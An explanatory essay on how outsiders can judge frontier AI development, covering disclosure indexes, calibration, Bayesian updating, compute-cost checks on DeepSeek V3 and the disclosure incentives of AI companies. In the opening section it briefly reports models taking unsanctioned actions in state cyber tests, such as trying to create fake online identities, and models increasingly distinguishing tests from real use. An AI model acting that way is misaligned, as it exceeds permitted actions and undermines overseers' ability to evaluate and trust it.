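# How outsiders can form accurate beliefs about frontier AI development

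## What is hidden about frontier AI development, and what is a calibrated belief about it?

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the state bodies that do this work. Their models are general-purpose software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write, program, answer questions or operate a computer. Training such a model takes compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the hardware capacity to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

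Most frontier AI development happens out of sight. Legislators, academics, journalists and voters see the finished products, some documents, the outsides of some buildings, and whatever a company or its staff choose to tell them. They still have to judge how large the latest training run was, what the newest models can do, and how carefully anyone tested them. The practical problem is to make these judgments with as much confidence as the evidence supports.

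### One model, from chips to release

Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages. A developer collects and cleans data, then runs pre-training, in which the model learns from that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses. The developer then builds the model into a product, deploys it, and keeps monitoring and updating it. Deployment can be internal, meaning the company uses the model in its own work, whether or not customers have it.

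GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good model to follow through these stages because OpenAI said more about it than developers often do. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company described the training run as its largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* says that its flagship Stargate site is in Abilene, runs on Oracle's cloud and Nvidia's GB200 systems, and was used to train the earlier GPT-5.5. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sold the chips, repeated the count in a reply to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the campus (The Next Web, 2026). Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped, but it is less well placed to know how many of them worked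 on one training run, for how long, and how much of the time they sat idle. The total compute depends on all of these, and "more than 100,000" gives only a minimum for the number of chips.

Disclosures about training data are even vaguer. EU law requires developers to publish a summary, and the form offers three ranges for the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the top range, more than 10 trillion, which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

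While OpenAI was still preparing the model, the public mostly had news reports. In one of them, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (10 August 2026), Dan Shipper, who runs a company called Every, described researchers' worry about a safety problem that was "apparently" wider than they had first thought. Readers got this account from Axios, which got it from Shipper, who was relaying the researchers' concerns. According to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not announce that training was complete until the week of the launch.

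OpenAI's safety page for Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Staff check whether the model behaves as the company intends, and they may not use it for work until it passes. An outsider learns from this that the check exists, but relies on OpenAI's word for how it works. Internal deployment also matters because models can help train other models. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Explaining Astra's behaviour would require knowing which models those were and what they corrected.

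Governments sometimes get more access than other outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a state testing body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Axios attributes most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users would be unlikely to discover all this. Semafor reports that OpenAI gave businesses access before academics and the general public, so that businesses could fix security weaknesses before a model with "critical" cyber capability spread.

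The table sets out roughly what each group can see at a typical Western developer. The details vary by company, country and contract.

| Stage | Staff | Investors | Governments | Outside researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Orders, layout, workloads | Spending plans, large contracts | Permits, power connections, export records | Satellite images, public filings | Announcements |
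| Training | Data, methods and failed runs, often only for their own team | Rough progress | Whatever a law or agreement obliges the developer to report | Almost nothing | Rumour; later, in the EU, a data summary |
| Internal testing | Full results, for those with access | At most a summary | Test access for a few state institutes | Access for a few invited assessors | Selected results, mostly at release |
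| Internal deployment | Daily use and logs | Claims about productivity | Little beyond some new reporting duties | Almost nothing | Company statements |
| Release and after | Usage data | Revenue, customer numbers | Incident reports under some laws; their own tests | The model's behaviour | The product and its documentation |

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on inputs such as data and compute, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and consequences. A company earns a point for each indicator if it discloses enough to meet the criterion, so the score measures how much a company discloses, not whether its disclosures are true.

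The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average company met 15% of the indicators on the properties of its training data, 25% on usage data, 26% on compute and 29% on impact. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators. IBM met all nine, but it put the cost of its model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

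Companies disclose more about test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, and four published evaluations of risk at release. None disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

The fall from 58 to 40 needs careful interpretation because the Index team rewrote the indicators for 2025. Of the new set, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. The team pointed out the change in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The list of companies also changed, and the four newcomers all landed in the bottom half. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The team used public material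 to compile reports for companies that submitted nothing, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies submitted themselves.

Comparing only the nine companies in both editions corrects for part of this. Their average fell from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, only about a third of the headline fall, and harder indicators may explain some of that. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer, a firm that sells to businesses, scored higher. Some companies also disclosed less in ways that no change of method can explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had given the size of its training text as 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. The low level in 2025 is much more certain than the size of the decline.

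### What is secret and what nobody knows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the main gaps in evidence about AI development to a lack of public information on how developers build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues single out systems that companies use internally but outsiders neither use nor understand. They write that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any on sale. The public learned of one in 2025, when an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

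Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons for silence, including trade secrets and security. Silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Outsiders also cannot repeat the work to find out what is hidden, because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

But much of what outsiders want to know is also unknown to the companies. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer. Their pre-release tests predict behaviour in real use poorly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Models have also become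 better at distinguishing tests from real use. Full disclosure would not resolve these uncertainties, so an outsider who assumes that OpenAI already has the answers will be overconfident about what a leak or an inspection could settle.

The review draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it has nothing on Astra. Its general diagnosis probably still holds.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

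With evidence like this, a sensible belief is usually a probability. A person is calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is measured over many claims, so a single 70% claim that turns out false is only weak evidence that she is poorly calibrated.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose there are 100 claims that a developer will release a model by a given date, and 40 come true. One forecaster gives every claim a 40% chance. Another gives a 70% chance to fifty of the claims, of which 35 come true, and a 10% chance to the other fifty, of which five do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first only gave the base rate, the share of all such claims that come true, which doesn't help anyone tell which releases to expect.

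The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures the difference. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the developer releases its model this quarter, 60% that the developer names its cloud provider, and 30% that a state institute publishes its own tests of the model. The first two happen and the third doesn't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, and their mean is about 0.097. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. In the example of the 100 claims, the forecaster who gives the base rate for every claim scores 0.24, and the one who distinguishes between claims scores 0.15.

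Squaring the gap also rewards honest reporting. If a person believes a claim has probability $q$ and reports $p$, her expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

Claims about hidden subjects are hard to score because scoring requires known outcomes. Many claims about the inside of a company are resolved years late or never, and the company has a large influence over which ones are resolved. If good news comes out sooner than bad, the claims available for scoring will make optimists look more accurate than they are. So a strong record on public questions is only indirect evidence of good judgement about private ones.

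### Updating on a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move a belief, and its handiest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

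Suppose an outsider assigns a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that a developer already uses its next flagship model internally. A newspaper then quotes an unnamed employee who says it does. She judges that such an article had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false, since employees can exaggerate and reporters can misunderstand. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 1 to 1 and her probability rises to 50%. The next day, a second newspaper quotes the same employee. Given the first article, the second was about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she should stay near 50%. If she multiplied the odds by 4 again, she would reach 80% by counting the same employee's statement twice.

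The same applies to refusals to comment. Anthropic gave Wan and colleagues the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. It would presumably have given that answer whatever the hidden facts were, so the answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of them.

### How precise a belief has to be

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A legislator voting on a safety rule faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because a rule passed early may be useless or harmful, while waiting may leave people exposed. Suppose she judges that failing to pass a needed rule would do four times as much harm as passing a needless one. She should vote for the rule whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%. She would vote the same way at 35% or 60%, so she doesn't need to settle which is right. If the estimates cluster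 around 20%, better evidence is very valuable because it could change her vote. Similarly, when a law applies only above a set amount of training compute, a factor-of-two error in estimating a model's compute matters only if the model is close to the threshold.

A researcher who studies trends needs a number with an error range and a definition that stays the same over time, because small errors compound. Costs that grow 3.5-fold a year rise about 43-fold in three years, while at 2.5-fold a year they rise about 16-fold. The Transparency Index is an example of a measure whose definition has changed.

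Voters choosing between candidates with different AI policies can manage with a rough idea of whether companies have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and whether anyone independent has tested them. Being wrong by two months about how far ahead the internal systems are would rarely change a vote, but believing that no such systems exist might.

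## How can an incomplete model of AI development still give right answers?

No outsider can hold a full picture of how OpenAI or Google builds an AI system, and probably no employee can either. People reason from simplified pictures, which psychologists call mental models. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that a person can decide what to do in time. His main example, as *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts, was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts turned by a crank. The machine looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea, but it works because it produces the same outputs as they do from the same inputs.

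Philip Johnson-Laird later set out a separate theory in his 1983 book *Mental Models*, in which a mental model has the same structure as the situation it represents. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives an example. Someone hears that A is left of B and that B is right of C. She may picture the row A, C, B and conclude that A is left of C. But the row C, A, B fits the description equally well, and there A is right of C. News about AI developers can lead to the same mistake. A reader who learns that a company has delayed a release may picture a safety problem, when a chip shortage would fit the news just as well.

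Mental models are also usable because they leave things out. According to *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, people tend to represent what is possible and omit what is impossible, which reduces the load on working memory. It is therefore more useful to ask which omissions matter than whether a model is complete.

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere compared scientific models to maps. A metro map keeps the order of the stations and the places where lines cross, but distorts most distances. Riders can use it to work out where to change trains, but it is little help in judging whether walking would be quicker. Giere held that we can't judge how good a map or model is without knowing what it will be used for. In a 2004 paper on scientific representation, Mauricio Suárez emphasised that a model must let a competent and informed person draw conclusions about the real thing by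 reasoning about the model, which philosophers call surrogate reasoning. Competence matters because a tourist who reads walking times off a good metro map will still get them wrong.

An incomplete model can still answer a question correctly if what it leaves out would not change the answer. For example, if a law applies above a set amount of compute, omitted factors don't matter as long as including them would leave the estimate on the same side of that threshold. An outsider usually doesn't know how much the omitted factors would add, but she can work out how large they would have to be to change the answer, and then judge whether they could plausibly be that large.

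### Compute, data and algorithms

Ben Buchanan gave policymakers a three-part model of AI in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Modern AI systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data, so an improvement in any of the three should produce more capable systems.

A simple formula connects compute and data. Training adjusts an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For each token of training text, this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. So

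$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the training compute in operations, $N$ is the number of parameters that the AI model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens.

Algorithms are harder to quantify, but a model of AI development that omits them gives wrong answers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese AI model from December 2024, but did much worse on tests. Ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI attributes the difference to DeepSeek-V3's better algorithms, and possibly also to better data.

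The pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year. It adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the improvement could be tenfold. Over two years, those rates compound to 16-fold and 100-fold reductions, so even an outsider who knew exactly how much compute a developer had would be unsure how capable its next system would be.

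Money, chips and people can be added to show where the three ingredients come from. Money buys or rents chips, and chips supply compute, though never as much as their specifications promise, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from each other. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into dollars this way:

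$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is in operations per second, and the 3600 converts seconds to hours. The two formulas leave out the people who design the algorithms, prepare the data and choose which experiments to run, as well as the experiments themselves. In January 2025, DeepSeek's published training cost showed how much that omission can matter.

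### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released V3 on 26 December 2024 with an unusually detailed account of the training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with US export rules. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, so the main run took 2.664 million chip-hours over about 55 days. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours on extending the length of text V3 can handle and 5,000 on post-training, for a total of 2.788 million. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

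DeepSeek measured only the hours. It calculated the dollar figure from an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which it may never have paid, since it refers to the cluster as its own.

Many people doubted that such a good AI model could have been trained in so few chip-hours. The small model of compute, data and chips can check this. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the main run on 14.8 trillion tokens needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Epoch AI assumed that each chip could perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision DeepSeek used. The reported chip-hours then imply a utilisation of about 23%.

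That is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on the same kind of chip. At those rates, the main run would take between 1.7 and 4.0 million chip-hours. At their assumed prices of $1.50 to $3 per hour, it would cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's figures are well inside both ranges. An outsider who knew only the model's size, the amount of data and the type of chip could have ruled out a final run costing $100 million.

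The check depends on DeepSeek's reported number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders can't count the tokens. Twice as many tokens would have doubled the cost. Epoch AI judged the reported 14.8 trillion to be in line with similar models and found no evidence of underreporting. It also remarked that the mediocre utilisation made it more puzzling why the run had cost so much.

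*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) came close to the same hours, estimating about 2.5 million chip-hours from a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter instead of DeepSeek's token count. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate depends on which parameters are counted, and the correct answer was already public when the paper used all 671 billion. That count gives 13.4 trillion tokens, while counting only the 37 billion parameters in use at any one time gives 0.74 trillion.

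### How the figure became the price of everything

DeepSeek stated that its figure covered only the "official training" and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one component of a system to find out how much it contributes.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before it answers and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests. People came to associate the cost figure with the new release. A week later, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reported in Fortune that the company said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost. By then US technology shares had suffered one of their largest one-day falls in recent memory, with Nvidia alone losing about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion.

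The $6 million figure was for V3, not R1. That was the smaller mistake, because R1 is V3 with further training, and Epoch AI estimated that the extra chip time cost around $1 million. The more serious mistake was treating the cost of one successful training run as the cost of developing the technology. Gavin Baker, a hedge fund manager whom McKenna quotes, pointed out that the technical report excluded the cost of earlier research. He argued that a $6 million run could produce a model of R1's quality only if the developer had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

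Other sceptics mistakenly focused on how many chips DeepSeek had instead of how many it used to train V3. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of US export controls. If so, that would matter a great deal for judging whether the controls worked, but it would be weak evidence about whether DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, because a company with 50,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one job.

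Investors wanted to know how much a company must spend to compete with OpenAI, and therefore how many chips developers would keep buying. A model that includes one training run and no research gives about $6 million for that spending, but the spending it leaves out is many times larger.

### How much was missing

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* made an early estimate that DeepSeek's experiments probably used two to four times as much compute as V3's reported training. Developers run such experiments to test ideas on many small models before they risk a large run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments and the reported training together would cost between $17 million and $28 million. The estimate is based on experience at another developer, the Allen Institute for AI, not on DeepSeek's records. The institute's staff fine-tuned about 1,000 models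 to find a satisfactory post-training method for its Tülu 3 model.

A later report from the same institute, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes some of this hidden work more exactly. For one stage of post-training, the developers tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. The two projects differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that DeepSeek counted only the runs that contributed to the finished product. The Olmo developers thought a single dollar figure would be unrepresentative, so they reported elapsed time, though they also mention that their training would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even their timeline mostly covers applying a finished recipe and leaves out the research behind it.

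Stronger evidence came in 2026, after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Their listing documents disclosed how much they had spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared this spending with the cost of the final training runs of each company's released models. They estimated those training costs with the formula above, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation and price.

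Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $500 million of $5 billion). MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research costs for those models. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosure covers rented compute but not hardware the company owns.

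If DeepSeek's share was within the range of these three companies, a $5.576 million final run would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of research compute. This estimate is rough because it relies on figures from other companies, and it leaves out salaries. However, it overlaps with the estimate from Interconnects, which is based on different evidence.

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues published a much larger figure. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them, and called the $6 million figure wrong. But their estimate measures something different from the $6 million figure. Servers last for years and serve many projects, and Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the chips and use them for financial trading, answering customers' requests, training and research. Only part of the hardware cost should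 therefore be counted toward V3.

Both figures could be right. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including some weaker versions of the H100. Running all year, 50,000 chips would supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3's reported training used 0.6% of that.

The table matches the available figures to questions they can help answer.

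| Question about DeepSeek | Rough answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to rent the chips for V3's official training? | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's own hours and assumed price |
| How much did R1 add? | $1 million | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| What would the compute cost if experiments are included? | $17 million to $58 million | Estimate by Interconnects; shares from Denain and Wu |
| What does a year of running the company cost? | Around $500 million | Estimate by Interconnects |
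| What did all the servers cost, including those shared with High-Flyer? | $1.6 billion | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |

The first row is the relevant one for a university that wants to repeat the training run. The rows nearer the bottom are more relevant to an official who wants to know what it takes to build a rival company, although a company that learns from others' results can skip many of the experiments. If imitation saves a lot of money, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive. Finding out how close Chinese systems are to American ones requires testing the systems themselves, because none of these costs measures that.

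### Why omissions are easy to miss

Anyone could read about the exclusion in the technical report, but people often don't notice gaps in their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores had fallen.

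Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day knows a lot about what it does, and may therefore feel that she knows something about how OpenAI makes it.

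Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues extended the experiment to public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. After each participant explained how two of the policies work, average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45, again on a seven-point scale. Opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3.

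In a second experiment with 112 people, explaining how a policy works moderated opinions, but listing reasons for one's position did not. In a third, 92 people were offered a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to a campaign group. Those with the strongest views donated less often after explaining the policy than after listing reasons.

Only part of this finding has been replicated. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second and third experiments in preregistered studies of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. FORRT's replication register entry, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. So asking supporters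 and opponents of an AI policy to write out how it works will probably make them less sure that they understand it, but there is little reason to expect it to bring their views closer together.

It is also unclear why confidence falls. People may run into specific gaps as they write, but Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain a zipper also made people less confident that they knew how snow forms. In two of their three experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a room instead, and its ratings fell too. In the first of these two, the drop was about half as large as among people who explained something. A loss of confidence can therefore reflect general humility, or even the effect of answering the same question twice, so it doesn't tell a person which part of her picture is missing.

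An outsider's written explanation of AI development can give right answers without being complete, because she or someone else can check it line by line. Science works even though scientists' own understanding is often coarse and full of gaps, as *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2012) points out. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends formal models and preregistration for finding the gaps that matter. To write a formula, she has to name every quantity she is counting, and a prediction she records in advance can turn out to be wrong.

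Pessimists about Nvidia on 27 January 2025 might have reasoned that DeepSeek had built a system as good as o1 for $6 million, that other developers could do the same, that they would therefore need fewer chips, and that Nvidia would earn less. But the $6 million leaves out the cost of research. The pessimists would also have been assuming that developers would keep building the same systems and serving the same number of customers as costs fell, when they could instead train larger systems or sell to more people. Patel and colleagues argued that demand for DeepSeek's models was already pushing up the price of H100s.

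## When should outsiders believe what AI companies and their staff say?

Outsiders could check DeepSeek's reported chip-hours with a formula, but they had to take its count of training tokens on trust. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even scientists depend on this kind of trust. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence alone. He concluded that a person can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it if she has good reason to think someone else has it. Outsiders often lack that good reason with frontier AI, because most people who have the evidence work for companies that gain or lose money depending on what others believe.

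### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice should choose between experts who contradict each other. She can listen to their arguments, compare their credentials and track records, consider what each stands to gain, and find out what third parties think of them and how many other experts take each side.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, is a fair trial for these tests. Anthropic had estimated that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive, but that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a gain of about five times would be enough, treating the gain as if everyone simply worked that much faster. A fourfold gain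 is therefore close to the doubling point by Redwood's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's.

A novice can follow both arguments without being able to judge them. The answer depends largely on how much progress comes from people's work and how much from computing power, and the companies hold most of the evidence on that. Goldman suggested watching which side answers the other's objections. This test favours Redwood, which published its reasoning in an appendix, but a company that keeps its data secret will do badly in a public debate even when it is right.

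Counting how many experts agree helps a little. Redwood mentions a model from another group, the AI Futures Project, in which the doubling point is about eight times. Goldman pointed out that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if he would have agreed with the first regardless of the truth. The two groups belong to the same small research community, so their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between unconnected groups. Credentials don't help here, because both sides have qualified researchers, and many of the people who could rate them work for a developer or rely on one for access.

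Anthropic's interests don't settle the matter either, because the company has incentives in both directions. A large productivity gain impresses investors, but a low estimate of overall progress keeps the company below its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

Track records are the best of Goldman's tests because a novice can sometimes check them herself, as when someone who knows no astronomy sees whether a predicted eclipse happens. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and in November the non-profit METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. On this evidence, Anthropic looks more accurate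 than Greenblatt, its critic. However, METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, it attributed most but not all of the acceleration to AI, and it relied on Anthropic's internal data.

OpenAI's record has the same weakness, because the company supplied both the forecast and the data that fits it. When GPT-5.5 came out, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised big leaps, as The Decoder reported, while a growing number of researchers saw language models as a dead end. OpenAI later published data in which its progress accelerates steeply during 2026.

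Promises are easier to check. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November gave them less.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a company with good evidence can, by disclosing it, force worse competitors to disclose theirs. Suppose a developer has tested how reliably its model refuses dangerous requests. The score is 90, 50 or 40, each equally likely, and the developer wants the public to think it is as high as possible. The developer can publish the true score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

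If developers always kept quiet, the public would estimate 60, the average. A developer with a 90 will therefore publish. The public then knows that a quiet developer has a 50 or a 40 and estimates 45, so a developer with a 50 will publish too. Only a developer with a 40 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the public can infer that any developer that stays quiet has a 40.

Now suppose that publishing helps competitors, and that this hurts the developer as much as losing 20 points in the public's estimate. A developer with a 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 70 and would get at most 60 by staying quiet. A developer with a 50 would end up with 30 if it published, which is worse than being taken for a 40, so it stays quiet. The public then can't tell a 50 from a 40, and its best estimate for a quiet developer is 45.

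Ronald Dye analysed a different obstacle in 1985: the public may not know whether the company has any evidence. Say that publishing is free again, but that half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove it. The public's estimate for an untested model is 60. If only developers with a 90 publish, the estimate after silence is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 60+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 50+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 40}{\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}} = 54$$

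A developer with a 50 does better by keeping quiet, and one with a 40 gets credit for 14 points it didn't earn.

When a company redacts a study to protect trade secrets, outsiders can't tell whether the redacted passages are also embarrassing. Anthropic redacted much of METR's study, and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

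A cleaner test came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Frontier developers usually guard such data closely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft soon published a respectable figure for its own model, much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. Anthropic published nothing, but it had just listed on the stock market and was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Its silence before that date is therefore weak evidence of a poor figure. Silence long afterwards would be somewhat stronger evidence, though Anthropic might still simply want to keep the figure secret.

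These models also assume that the evidence is fixed, but a company can influence which evidence exists. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe firms that steer what research gets done, control who sees it, influence how much others trust it, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all. A developer that expects a bad score on a test can choose not to run it, then truthfully say that it has no result.

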